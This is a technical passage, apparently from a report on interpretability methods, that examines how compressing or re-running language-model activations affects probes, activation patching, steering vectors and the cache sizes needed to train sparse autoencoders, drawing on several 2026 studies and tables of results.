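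The probe's direction matters a great deal for steering or for comparing directions between layers or concepts, but little if the researcher only wants to know whether a property can be read from the cache. It may also matter when the probe runs on a different kind of text, because activations that barely varied along a discarded direction in the training data might vary more in the new text.

Claims about the model need even more care. As with learned codes, a probe may fail only because the codec removed the information.

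### What pooled activations can and cannot show

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They studied five small vision-language models, one of them in two versions. In these models, a vision encoder turns image patches into vectors, and a language model uses the vectors to answer questions about the image.

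The team used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. They then trained probes at every layer to tell the images apart. They saved activations in fp32, but keeping the vector for every patch, for thousands of images and dozens of layers, would have taken too much storage. They therefore compressed the activations in two ways:

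- **Average pooling** replaces the vectors for all the patches with their average. A probe that fails on this average shows only that individual patch vectors do not linearly encode the concept. The information could still lie in how the patches are arranged.
- **Region pooling** averages the left and right parts of the image separately and stores both averages. The team used it for concepts that depend on left and right. If a probe fails here, the team can conclude with more confidence that the layer does not linearly encode the concept.

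Scores in the blinker test are corrected for chance, so guessing scores 0% and a perfect probe scores 100%. In the vision encoder, probes on the overall average stayed close to 0%. For trucks five metres away, probes on the region averages reached about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL. A lit left blinker and a lit right blinker add similar vectors to the overall average, so it loses most of the difference between the two images.

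With only the average-pooled activations, Theodoridis and colleagues might have located the information in the wrong part of the model. Probes on those activations jumped from roughly 10% to 90% in the middle layers of the language model, as if the information first appeared there. The region averages show that the vision encoders of at least two models had already preserved it. They conclude that the language model uses the spatial layout it receives to make the answer explicit. Higher numerical precision would not have helped, because both sets of activations were already in fp32.

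The study also depends on the probes' directions. The team found that probes for a pedestrian and for a traffic barrel had more similar weights than probes for unrelated concepts, and took this as evidence that the probes had learned the general concept of presence. A codec that changed the directions could distort this comparison without lowering any probe's accuracy.

### Training at one precision and running at another

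A team that monitors a model with a probe usually trains the probe on stored activations but runs it on new ones. Even without compression, the same text may produce different activations the second time, because the model may run at another precision or process a different number of texts at once. This batch size affects the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results.

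In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes for sentiment and spam on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri trained each probe on activations computed at one precision in batches of four, then ran it unchanged on activations computed at other precisions and batch sizes. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 points across 1,392 comparisons. In a separate comparison at the final layer, 0.076% of individual predictions changed, or about one in 1,300.

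Khatri found that changing only the batch size in bf16 changed the activations by a median of 1.3% in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In a separate experiment, rotated 8-bit storage of GPT-2's activations had an error of 0.55%. If the storage error is similar in the larger models, an 8-bit cache adds about as much error as a change of batch size, or less. This is an inference, since Khatri did not test compressed storage.

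The problem is larger for probes that read generated text, because tiny rounding differences can change the model's next word, and from then on the probe reads a different text. With bf16, two runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth generated token in 25% of cases. The table combines results from all of Khatri's changes in precision and batch size.

| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | With matching tokens | With different tokens | Change in accuracy |
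|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the twentieth token, nine times as many verdicts changed as the change in accuracy suggests, because some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A fair test of a codec should therefore compare verdicts example by example. It should also run the model on the saved token IDs of the original answer, because generating a new answer would mix the effect of the codec with the effect of different text.

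One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in fp16, overflowed as described earlier, and 80% of its stored arrays contained invalid values. Khatri excluded it from the results.

Many deployed models also store their weights in 8 or 4 bits, which changes the activations while the model is running. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on the original models and left unchanged performed clearly worse after the models were fine-tuned on refusals, but that quantizing the weights alone caused no comparable drop. A preliminary check in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) similarly found that the separation of safety concepts in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed by at most 4.4% between 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

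A model's behaviour can change even when a learned direction stays mostly the same. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined a model that had learned to prefer pandas through fine-tuning. A 4-bit version and a version with random noise of the same size both kept about 90% of the learned direction's orientation. The 4-bit version raised the probability of answering "panda" by up to 16 points, while the noise never raised it. A probe could therefore work equally well on two versions of a model that behave differently.

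### Strict thresholds and rare positives

A monitor that checks millions of messages must raise very few false alarms, so its threshold must be far above most of the negative scores. Small errors matter more at such a high threshold than they do for overall accuracy. The following table continues the example with average scores of 2 and −2, assuming normally distributed scores and random errors. For the last column, the threshold is reset after compression so that one negative example in a thousand still triggers an alarm.

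| Typical error in the score | Accuracy | Positives detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 69% |

The larger error lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points but lowers the detection rate by 13 points. If the team kept the old threshold instead, the false-alarm rate would nearly triple, to 0.29%. The error of 0.1 that well-designed 4-bit storage adds in this example makes little difference even here.

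There appears to be no published test of how compressed caches affect probes at strict thresholds. The closest measurement is Khatri's, in which detection on sentiment and spam tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate changed by at most 0.34 points. These tasks are easy, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to compression because their positive and negative scores lie closer together.

Rounding errors may matter more when positive examples are rare, because the probe has few examples over which they can average out. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. They did not vary the storage precision.

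Good 4-bit storage should do little harm in this setting. Its rounding error does not average out, but neither do the natural differences between examples, which are usually much larger. If the rounding error is a tenth as large as those differences and independent of them, it increases the total variation by only 0.5%. This estimate does not apply to naive 4-bit storage, which can delete the same weak signal from every positive example.

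A few positive activations take up almost no space, so a team can keep them in their original precision. But if the team trains a probe on uncompressed positives and 4-bit negatives, the probe could learn to recognise the storage format instead of the property. The team should pass both classes through the same codec before training and keep the original positives to check the result.

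## Can compressed activations be put back into the model for patching and steering?

In the one test available, well-designed 4-bit storage was accurate enough for computing steering vectors. No published study appears to have tested activation patching from a compressed cache, so researchers have to estimate the effect of compression error from related experiments. Patching is more sensitive to this error because it usually inserts a single stored vector with all of its error, whereas a steering vector is an average of many.

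### Where storage error enters a patching experiment

The patching example at the start of the report took an activation from a donor prompt, "The capital of France is", and put it into a run on a recipient prompt, "The capital of Italy is". With a compressed cache, storage error enters at the second of four steps:

1. Record the donor's activation $x_d$ at one site and one token.
2. Encode and store it, then decode it when needed. The decoded vector is $x_d + e$, where $e$ is the storage error.
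3. Replace the recipient's activation $x_r$ at the same site with $x_d + e$.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure the output, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.)

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches single attention heads in this way. Each patch writes the donor's cached head output into the recipient run at one position, while all other heads, positions and MLP blocks run unmodified.

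Every later layer therefore computes from the error as well as from the activation. If $m(x)$ is the measured output as a function of the patched vector, then for a small error

$$m(x_d + e) \approx m(x_d) + \nabla m(x_d) \cdot e$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each channel. It plays the same role as a probe's weights, so only the part of the error along the gradient matters. Unlike a probe's weights, the gradient changes from prompt to prompt.

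The storage error in the probe example is about 0.1 in each of 768 channels, with random signs, so the error vector has a length of about 2.8. If the gradient of the logit difference has a length of 0.5, this error typically shifts the logit difference by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is negligible for a patch that raises it by 4. An error of the same length pointing along the gradient would shift it by 1.4, about a third of the patch's effect.

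The usual relative error can be misleading here because it compares the error with the length of the whole activation. A patch changes the output through the difference between the donor and recipient activations, $x_d - x_r$, which may be much shorter. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured this difference in Llama-3.1-8B. The donor prompt contained ten correct English-to-Spanish translations, and the recipient prompt contained the same words with the translations shuffled. At the last token, after block 8, the difference had a median length of only 0.78.

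A storage error that is small relative to the activation may be large relative to the change under study. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) reports an average activation length of 9.4 at layer 16 of the instruction-tuned version of this model. A 10% storage error there would have a length of 0.94, more than the entire difference at block 8. The layers and model versions differ, so this comparison is only good to an order of magnitude. A random error would also affect the model less than its length suggests, since in 4,096 dimensions its cosine with the gradient is typically about 1/64.

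A patch can also fail for reasons unrelated to storage. Shih and colleagues found that patching the donor activation at that single layer produced almost none of the effect of patching that layer and every later one (−1.5% in Llama, and 1.4% in Qwen2.5-7B on a task of changing verbs to the past tense). A researcher who got the same result from a compressed cache might wrongly blame the codec.

When a researcher patches the same token after every layer, each inserted vector overwrites the previous one, so storage errors don't add up at that token. Its next-token prediction depends only on the vector inserted after the last layer. Earlier errors can still affect later tokens, because attention there uses keys and values computed from the patched vectors.

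### Why averaging helps steering vectors

A common steering vector is the difference between two averages, one over $n$ examples with a property and one over $n$ examples without it. If storage adds independent random errors of typical size $s$ to a channel, the error in the steering vector has a typical size of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 512 examples in each set, the error is 16 times smaller than in a single stored activation.

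This requires errors that vary in sign from example to example. In standardized 4-bit storage, a channel's values usually spread over several steps, so some round up and others round down. In naive 4-bit storage, a channel that rounds to zero on every example averages zero in both sets, so any difference between the sets disappears regardless of $n$. A constant offset is harmless because subtracting one average from the other cancels it.

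Researchers usually multiply the steering vector by a coefficient before adding it, which also multiplies the error. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shih and colleagues used the average of 45 prompts and a coefficient of 15. If they had computed that average from stored activations with random errors, the error in the added vector would have been $15/\sqrt{45}$, or about 2.2, times the error of a single activation. The coefficient scales the signal equally, so the vector's direction is no less accurate, but the error added to the model is larger than it would be after averaging alone.

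### Yeung's steering test

Yeung computed steering vectors from compressed activations for the two probing datasets, SST-2 and AG News, and added them to the residual stream. Yeung then compared their effects with those of vectors computed from uncompressed activations. The baseline was the difference in effect between vectors computed from two halves of the same data.

The cosines in the table compare the steering vectors themselves. The "change in effect" is a multiple of the baseline, so a value above 1 is a failure.

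| Cache | SST-2, cosine | SST-2, change in effect | AG News, cosine | AG News, change in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1.0000 | 0.001 | 1.0000 | 0.002 |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 1.0000 | 0.003 | 1.0000 | 0.007 |
| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | 0.9999 | 0.056 | 1.0000 | 0.053 |
| PCA, 256 dimensions | 0.9991 | 0.245 | 0.9998 | 0.276 |
| 4-bit, naive | 0.8763 | 2.354 | 0.7901 | 13.713 |

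The baseline is lenient, because averages over half the data are noisier than averages over all of it. Yeung estimates that a like-for-like limit would be about 0.5. The first three codecs are far below even that. PCA passes on average, but on AG News it exceeded the stricter limit in 51 of 400 random splits. Naive 4-bit storage failed in at least 399 of 400 splits on both tasks. Changing the steering strength or using prompts that matched the task did not change which methods passed.

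PCA preserved these steering directions much better than probe directions, probably because the difference between two averages lay mostly along high-variance directions, which PCA keeps. The result may not hold for subtler behaviours, whose steering vectors could lie partly in the directions PCA removes.

A vector that fails this test may still steer the model. On SST-2, the effect of the naive 4-bit vector had a cosine of 0.97 with that of the original, so it might well make text more positive. On AG News the cosine was 0.83. The test measures whether two vectors change the model's predictions in the same way, but doesn't check whether the generated text has the intended property. It also covers only two simple classification tasks, presumably on GPT-2 small, and leaves out 4-bit storage that standardizes the channels without rotating them.

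### Errors of equal size can do unequal damage

The gradient formula implies that two errors of the same length can have very different effects. In an early example from 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions changed a model's output more than random errors of the same length did. This may be because a reconstruction omits structured information that later layers use, while a random error falls mostly in directions that have little effect on those layers.

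A researcher who patches with the reconstruction $\hat{x}_d$ therefore makes two changes at once, the intended one and the reconstruction error. The recipient's own activation is available during the run, so it is possible to add only the difference between the two reconstructions:

$$x_r + (\hat{x}_d - \hat{x}_r)$$

Like Yeung's feature-removal experiment, this keeps the part of the recipient's activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It cannot recover information about the donor that the SAE code left out.

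More recent evidence comes from the experiments with 4-bit rounding by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, described earlier. If errors are independent of the gradient, the first-order term averages to zero over many examples. The average damage then depends on the second-order term, which they approximate as

$$\sum_j F_j\,e_j^2$$

where $F_j$ is the average squared gradient in channel $j$. The signs of the errors don't appear in this formula, so flipping them at random should make no difference. In practice, flipping them greatly reduced the damage, just as replacing the errors with random noise did.

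As with probes, the extra damage comes from values that round to zero. If $Z$ is the set of channels that become zero, the first-order change in the output is

$$-\sum_{j \in Z} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j}\,x_j$$

These terms can reinforce one another if the channels jointly carry a signal that later layers use. Flipping the signs of the errors breaks that pattern without changing their sizes.

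A vector's crest factor, which is its largest magnitude divided by its root-mean-square value, takes little compute and can warn that naive 4-bit rounding will erase many channels. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured crest factors of 7 to 47 on the inputs to the models' weight matrices without rotation, and 3.5 to 3.9 after a full rotation. Naive 4-bit rounding sets every value with a magnitude below a fourteenth of the maximum to zero. In a 768-channel vector with a single outlier and a crest factor of 14, this would zero about three quarters of the channels, assuming the others follow a bell curve. It would zero only about a fifth in a vector with no outlier and a crest factor of 3.7.

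Storing a few sensitive components more precisely may not solve the problem. Patching experiments in three of the models showed that the damage to retrieval passed through a few dozen attention heads rather than a single one. Keeping those heads at 8 bits did not restore retrieval. Four other attempts also failed, including one that protected the directions to which the loss was most sensitive.

Random noise can also do more harm than real rounding error of the same size. In Llama-3.2-3B, with rotation and 4-bit rounding at the input of every linear layer, Gaussian noise of matched size gave the same perplexity as the real rounding error but lost 3.1 times as much accuracy on trivia questions. Matched noise is therefore an unreliable substitute for a codec's real error, and measuring only perplexity would not have revealed the difference.

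### When the later run differs from the recorded one

Patching inserts a stored vector into a new run of the model. If the new run differs from the original in precision, batch size, software or hardware, the mismatch adds error beyond the storage error. This added error can exceed the storage error, since a bf16 forward pass or a different batch size can change activations more than rotated 8-bit storage does.

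Small numerical differences can change the text a model generates. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in bf16 and fp16 on the same hardware, always choosing the most likely next token. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Deterministic software settings made repeated runs in the same format identical, but the outputs still differed between formats. Other studies they cite attribute similar differences to batching and to how the GPU schedules its calculations.

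TinyLlama-1.1B produced different text in the two formats for 59 of 100 maths prompts. At the point of divergence, the median logit gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases they were exactly tied. Among prompts that gave the same text in both formats, the median gap was 5.9. A changed word is therefore poor evidence that a patch had a large effect, since a tiny storage error could also break a tie.

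Running a model on the same hardware and in the same number format doesn't guarantee the same results. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared generation with a key-value cache to recomputing the whole text at every step, using three models in fp16 on maths problems. The two methods add numbers in different orders, and their outputs diverged in every case within the limit of 128 new tokens. In fp32, no tokens changed. This matters for stored activations because researchers often record them by processing whole texts at once, while later generation normally uses a key-value cache.

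Chodavarapu and Xu also tried to undo the divergence by patching the residual stream. The median recovery was below 1%, and patching all layers at once made the divergence worse on average. They attribute this to the key-value cache, which carries earlier rounding errors into every later step. The cache would also preserve a storage error introduced by a patch, so correcting the patched token later would not remove the error from the keys and values already computed.

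As with probes, a fair test of patching uses the same token IDs in both runs. It should compare the runs' logits, and ideally both runs use the same precision, batch size and software as the original recording.

#### Steering a model with compressed weights

A larger mismatch arises when researchers compute a steering vector on one version of a model and apply it to a version with compressed weights. Bhandari and Wade studied steering in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with weights in 16 bits, 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (NF4, a format designed for normally distributed weights). They kept the activations in 16 bits throughout, so they did not test a compressed activation cache.

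A separate steering vector was computed for each version of a model from the same pairs of examples. Cosine similarities with the vectors from the 16-bit versions were 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit versions and 0.945 to 0.990 for the 4-bit versions. Llama-3.1-8B was the most sensitive to 4-bit weights and Gemma-2-9B the least.

These cosines are lower than the 0.9999 or more that Yeung measured for rotated 4-bit caches, although the models and tasks differ. A likely reason is that compressed weights shift activations in the same way on many examples, so averaging doesn't remove the change. For steering, using a vector from a different version of the model may therefore introduce more error than storing activations carefully in 4 bits.

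Steering still worked in the compressed models. Bhandari and Wade adjusted the steering strength so that each version changed the sentiment of its text by the same amount, then measured how much accuracy fell on maths problems. Across three models, accuracy fell 1.0 percentage point less with 8-bit weights than with 16-bit weights (90% confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 points more), which meets their standard for equivalence. The result for 4-bit weights was inconclusive.

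Getting the same effect took 0.74 to 1.12 times the steering strength needed with the 16-bit version, so a coefficient may need recalibration when the weights change. Recalibration matters most near the strength at which steering breaks down. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of Mistral-7B's reasoning, the outputs were reliable only for coefficients between −4 and 4. Stronger steering made the model stop immediately or run on without finishing.

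None of these experiments applied a 16-bit model's vector to a compressed version of that model. Bhandari and Wade left that test for later work, although it is the closest to computing a vector from an old cache and using it in a newly compressed model.

#### A tolerance that bf16 could not meet

Rounding can also invalidate a control. Shih and colleagues built a comparison vector nearly perpendicular to their steering vector, with the same length and the same first-order effect on the output. They had decided in advance that the lengths must match to within one part in 100,000. After conversion to bf16, the mismatch reached 9.8 parts in 100,000 for Qwen and 12.4 for Llama. They kept the criterion and treated the comparison as inconclusive.

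Errors of this size are unsurprising, since rounding 3,584 numbers to bf16 independently should change a vector's length by roughly 3 parts in 100,000, and by more on some prompts. A tolerance should therefore allow for the format in which the vector enters the model, and the researcher should check the vector's length after converting it to that format.

### A self-patching control

Small patching experiments don't need compression, and a researcher who has kept the token IDs can rerun the model on a few donor prompts from a large cache. Compression matters when an experiment uses so many donors that rerunning them takes too long.

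For that case, a useful control would be to patch a run with a decoded copy of its own activation. This is a proposal, not established practice, though parts of it have precedents. Shih and colleagues list an "identity" condition among the controls for their experiments on editing a model's internal state. Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced a model's residual stream at one block with a quantized copy of itself, but they did this to study low-precision inference, not to check a patching experiment.

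The control would use a sample of recipient prompts and insert a different vector in each run:

| Vector inserted into the recipient run | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Gives the normal output |
| Its own activation, unchanged | Should reproduce the normal output exactly; otherwise the patching code is faulty or the runs don't match |
| Its own activation, encoded and decoded | Isolates the effect of storage error |
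| Its own activation from an earlier recording, decoded | Adds any mismatch between the recording and the current run |
| The donor's original activation | Gives the patching effect without compression |
| The donor's decoded activation | Gives the patching effect with compression |

If putting a run's own activation back into the model reproduces the normal output, but putting it back after encoding and decoding does not, the storage error must be the cause. This test should measure the same output as the experiment. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's experiments, the best-tuned 4-bit settings raised perplexity by 6% to 16% but lowered accuracy on factual questions by 10% to 23%, so a small change in perplexity would not rule out a larger effect on a fact-retrieval experiment.

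As with probe verdicts, the researcher should look at the shift on each prompt as well as the average, because opposite shifts can cancel.

The storage effect can't be subtracted from the patching effect, because errors inside a model don't simply add up. In one test on Qwen3-4B, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that one part of the rounding error damaged retrieval more on its own than the whole error did. The donor's activation also has a different error from the recipient's, and the output may have a different gradient at the donor's activation. The last two rows of the table address this by comparing the original and decoded donor activations directly. These comparisons require rerunning only the sample's donor prompts.

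Other controls should use the same codec, for the same reason that a probe's positive and negative examples should. The circuit study described above compared each matched donor with one that followed the same rule but used different tokens, and also patched randomly chosen heads. With a compressed cache, all of these activations would have to pass through the codec. The codec also needs testing at the site of the patch, because the head outputs in that study may have different outliers from the residual stream. Yeung tested compressed caches only on the residual stream.

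## How many tokens must be stored, and which ones?

An SAE can train on the same stored activations many times, which reduces the number that must be stored. In the largest published test, 20 million stored activations, each read 64 times, gave almost the same reconstruction quality as 1.28 billion fresh ones for a dictionary of 16,000 features. Larger dictionaries needed more stored activations. Researchers who only train probes often store a single vector per text, but every way of discarding tokens rules out some later analyses.

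### Unique activations and presentations

As before, $N$ is the number of presentations (activations used to train the SAE, counting repeats) and $U$ is the number of unique activations in the cache. Training passes over the cache $N/U$ times, and making more than one pass is called replay. Replay gives the SAE more chances to learn the features in the cache, but the SAE still can't learn a feature that never occurs there.

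If tokens were independent samples, a feature active on a fraction $p$ of all tokens would be absent from the cache with probability

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

The table applies this to a feature that is active on one token in ten million.

| Unique activations | Expected occurrences | Chance that the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2 | 14% |
| 40 million | 4 | 1.8% |
| 80 million | 8 | 0.03% |
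| 160 million | 16 | about one in ten million |

A feature that is present in the cache may still be too rare to learn. If it occurs about once in 10 million tokens, a cache of 20 million unique activations contains it about twice. Over 64 passes, the SAE trains on it about 128 times, as often as it would with 1.28 billion fresh tokens. But those 128 examples come from only two contexts instead of 128 different ones, so the SAE has little basis for separating the feature from whatever else the two contexts contain.

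Real tokens are not independent either. As Koriagin and colleagues point out, activations from the same context are correlated, so the formula cannot guarantee that a given amount of data is enough. For example, a rare disease is mentioned many times in a text about it but never in most other texts. If the feature above had the same overall frequency but always occurred in bursts of ten within one document, a burst would begin only once in 100 million tokens. The chance of missing the feature in 20 million consecutive tokens would rise from 14% to 82%, and it would still be 20% with 160 million. A cache drawn from many documents therefore covers rare features better than an equally large cache drawn from a few long ones.

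### How large a cache reaches the plateau

Koriagin and colleagues varied $U$ and $N$ separately. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on residual-stream activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, collected on web text. These SAEs keep 32 features active per token on average, but the number can vary between tokens. The 96 training runs covered every combination of four dictionary sizes, three training budgets, and eight cache sizes. The largest cache supplied a fresh activation at every step, while the smallest was 128 times smaller and had to be read 128 times.

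They judged each SAE by its explained variance, the share of variance in a million held-out activations that its reconstructions account for. Explained variance was clearly lower with small caches, and it rose quickly and then levelled off as the cache grew. At 128 million presentations, the 16k dictionary explained 58.0% of the variance when trained on 1 million unique activations and 63.9% when every activation was fresh.

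The recommended cache is the smallest one whose explained variance is within 0.005 of the best run with the same dictionary and budget. The last two columns of the table are for 1.28 billion presentations, with activations stored in 16 bits.

| Dictionary size | 128M presentations | 640M presentations | 1.28B presentations | Cache size | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8M | 20M | 20M | 153 GiB | 64 times |
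| 32k | 16M | 40M | 40M | 305 GiB | 32 times |
| 64k | 16M | 80M | 80M | 610 GiB | 16 times |
| 128k | 16M | 80M | 160M | 1.19 TiB | 8 times |

At the largest budget, the required cache doubles each time the dictionary doubles. For the three smaller dictionaries, it stays the same between 640 million and 1.28 billion presentations, so any further training only reuses cached activations and the saving grows with the budget. The 128k dictionary needs a smaller cache at the lower budgets only because it is undertrained there. Its best explained variance was 0.673 at 128 million presentations and 0.720 at 1.28 billion.

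The doubling may mean that the plateau marks the point at which a cache has enough examples of typical features. If 32 of 16k features are active on each token, the average feature occurs about 39,000 times in 20 million tokens. In the 128k dictionary, the average feature is eight times rarer, so it takes 160 million tokens to reach the same count. The plateau is much weaker evidence about features that occur only a few times, because they contribute almost nothing to explained variance and a small dictionary may have no room for them.

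### What a repeated activation is worth

To predict the plateau for other settings, Koriagin and colleagues converted each combination of $U$ and $N$ into an effective number of activations. They borrowed the formula from research on training language models on repeated text. It assumes that the value of a repeat declines exponentially, so that the $r$-th repeat is worth $e^{-r/R^*}$ of a fresh activation. Adding up $R = N/U - 1$ repeats gives

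$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, a repeat is nearly as good as a fresh activation and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $N$. When $R$ is much larger, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches a ceiling of $U(1+R^*)$, and further passes are useless. A second formula predicts the explained variance for a dictionary of size $D$:

$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

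The $A$ term is the loss from a limited dictionary, and the $B$ term is the loss from limited data. Letting $R^*$ depend on the dictionary size, as $R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}$, improved the fit. The fitted constants reproduce the measured results if $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions. $R^*$ is then about 24 for the 16k dictionary and 8 for the 128k dictionary, so the benefit of repeating data diminishes sooner for larger dictionaries.

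For the 16k dictionary with 20 million activations and 64 passes, $R$ is 63 and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 465 million. The formula predicts an explained variance 0.009 below that of a fully fresh run. The measured drop was less than 0.005, so following the formula would have meant storing 40 million activations when 20 million were enough. The same thing happened in six of the twelve combinations of dictionary and budget, and in the other six the formula matched the measurements.

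The formula is only about this precise, because its typical error, 0.0048, is nearly as large as the tolerance of 0.005. It is useful as a starting point for a new project, but a better guide is to do two pilot runs at the planned budget, one with twice the cache of the other. If the explained variance barely changes, the smaller cache is large enough by this measure.

### How far the result extends

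The plateau also appeared in every other setting that Koriagin and colleagues tried. With a 32k dictionary and 1.28 billion presentations, they found it at layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B and near the middle of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At 640 million presentations, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all reached it at 40 million unique activations. SAEs trained on activations from Python code also needed 40 million, and those trained on activations from mathematical text needed 80 million. A cache size measured on web pages may therefore be too small for another kind of text.

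The required cache size also depends on the tolerance. At 640 million presentations, halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the required cache for three of the four dictionary sizes. Doubling the tolerance to 0.01 halved the required cache for three of the four.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Each point in the main grid is a single training run without error bars, and random variation between runs could matter at a tolerance as small as 0.005. The tested cache sizes differ by factors of two, so the threshold for the 16k dictionary could be anywhere between 10 and 20 million. The SAEs also trained for at most 1.28 billion presentations, while Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion.

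Explained variance is also an incomplete measure of an SAE. Koriagin and colleagues ran a standard set of further tests on 24 of their SAEs, including one for feature absorption, in which a concept's main feature fails to activate on some tokens because other features have partly replaced it. For the 32k and 64k dictionaries, absorption rose as the cache grew, so more data made these SAEs worse on this measure.

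In another test, a language model describes each feature, and the description is scored by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Scores came close to their best at 40 million unique activations for the 16k dictionary and at 160 million for the other two, which is two to four times the cache size recommended on the basis of explained variance. The differences in score were small, so the recommended caches did no obvious harm, but a team that cares most about interpretable features has a reason to store more.

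None of these tests shows whether the same features reappear. Ghosh and colleagues found that TopK-style SAEs became more reproducible with more data, and so did standard ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The share of features that closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million activations was 28% with 5 million activations and 47% with 50 million. But they used each activation only once, so the SAEs with less varied data also got less training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

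### Fresh text, replay and equal bytes

Yeung compared the individual features that SAEs for GPT-2 small learned from replayed and fresh text. Some SAEs were trained on a cache of 20 million tokens, repeated about five times, and others on 98 million different tokens, each used once. The seed floor, the share of features that reappear when only the training seed changes, was 33.3% with replay and 33.4% with fresh text, so repeating the text didn't make the SAEs more alike. Standardized 4-bit storage retained 38.7% of the features with replay and 38.8% with fresh text.

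Two SAEs trained with the same seed, one on fresh text and one on replayed text, shared 84% to 86% of their features. This probably overstates how interchangeable the two kinds of data are, because the runs used identical batches for the first 4,800 of 24,000 steps, and early training strongly influences which features an SAE learns.

A fixed amount of disk space holds more tokens at lower precision. Yeung compared 20 million tokens in fp16 with 79 million in standardized 4-bit form, about 31 GB in each case. To avoid favouring either cache, Yeung scored the SAEs trained on them only against fp32 SAEs trained on fresh text with other seeds. The SAEs from both caches scored 32.6%, and the fp32 SAEs matched one another at 33.4%. SAEs trained on the 20 million tokens in naive 4-bit form scored only 15.9%, so the test could detect a bad cache.

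The tie is to be expected given the plateau. The dictionary had 12,288 features, and 8 million unique activations were enough for a slightly larger dictionary on Llama at a similar budget. If 20 million tokens were already enough to reach the plateau, 59 million more would have added little.

The extra text might still help with rare features, which Yeung's count doesn't include. For a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens, going from 20 to 79 million independent tokens lowers the chance of missing it from 14% to 0.04%. This favors storing more tokens in 4 bits when looking for rare features, although no experiment has confirmed the benefit.

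Storing fewer activations can be combined with storing each one in fewer bits. The 20 million Llama activations recommended for a 16k dictionary would take about 38 GiB in standardized 4-bit form, compared with 9.54 TiB for the full 16-bit set. Yeung tested 4-bit storage and replay together only on small models.

### Choosing positions within a text

Once a team has decided how many activations to store, it has to choose which ones. The table lists common choices and the analyses each one rules out unless the team runs the model again.

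| What the cache holds | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A random sample of positions from each text | Following a feature from one token to the next; patching a whole phrase |
| Every position except start and padding tokens | Almost nothing, if one copy of the start token's activation is kept |
| The last token of each text | Training a general SAE; finding which words carry the evidence; patching earlier tokens |
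| The average over each text | The same, and also reading exact SAE features for any token |
| Averages over many texts | Training a probe on individual examples; counting its errors |

**Sampling positions.** In its 2023 SAE work, Anthropic sampled some positions from each context and shuffled the activations together. Sampling spreads a fixed number of activations over more documents. A cache of 20 million activations can hold every position of about 19,500 texts of 1,024 tokens, or 64 positions from each of 312,500 texts. In the example of a feature that occurs in bursts of ten, sampling lowers the chance of missing the feature from 82% to about 22%. However, the model has to process 16 times as much text to fill the same cache.

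The sample should normally be random. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen and so favours unusual, large activations. With 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, farthest-point sampling raised the average vector length 29% above that of the full stream, while random sampling left it unchanged. SAEs trained on random samples reconstructed activations better and did better on most tests of changing the model through SAE features. Farthest-point sampling gave features that were easier to describe in 79% of the comparisons, but it distorts how often each feature appears in the cache, so frequencies measured there would be wrong for ordinary text.

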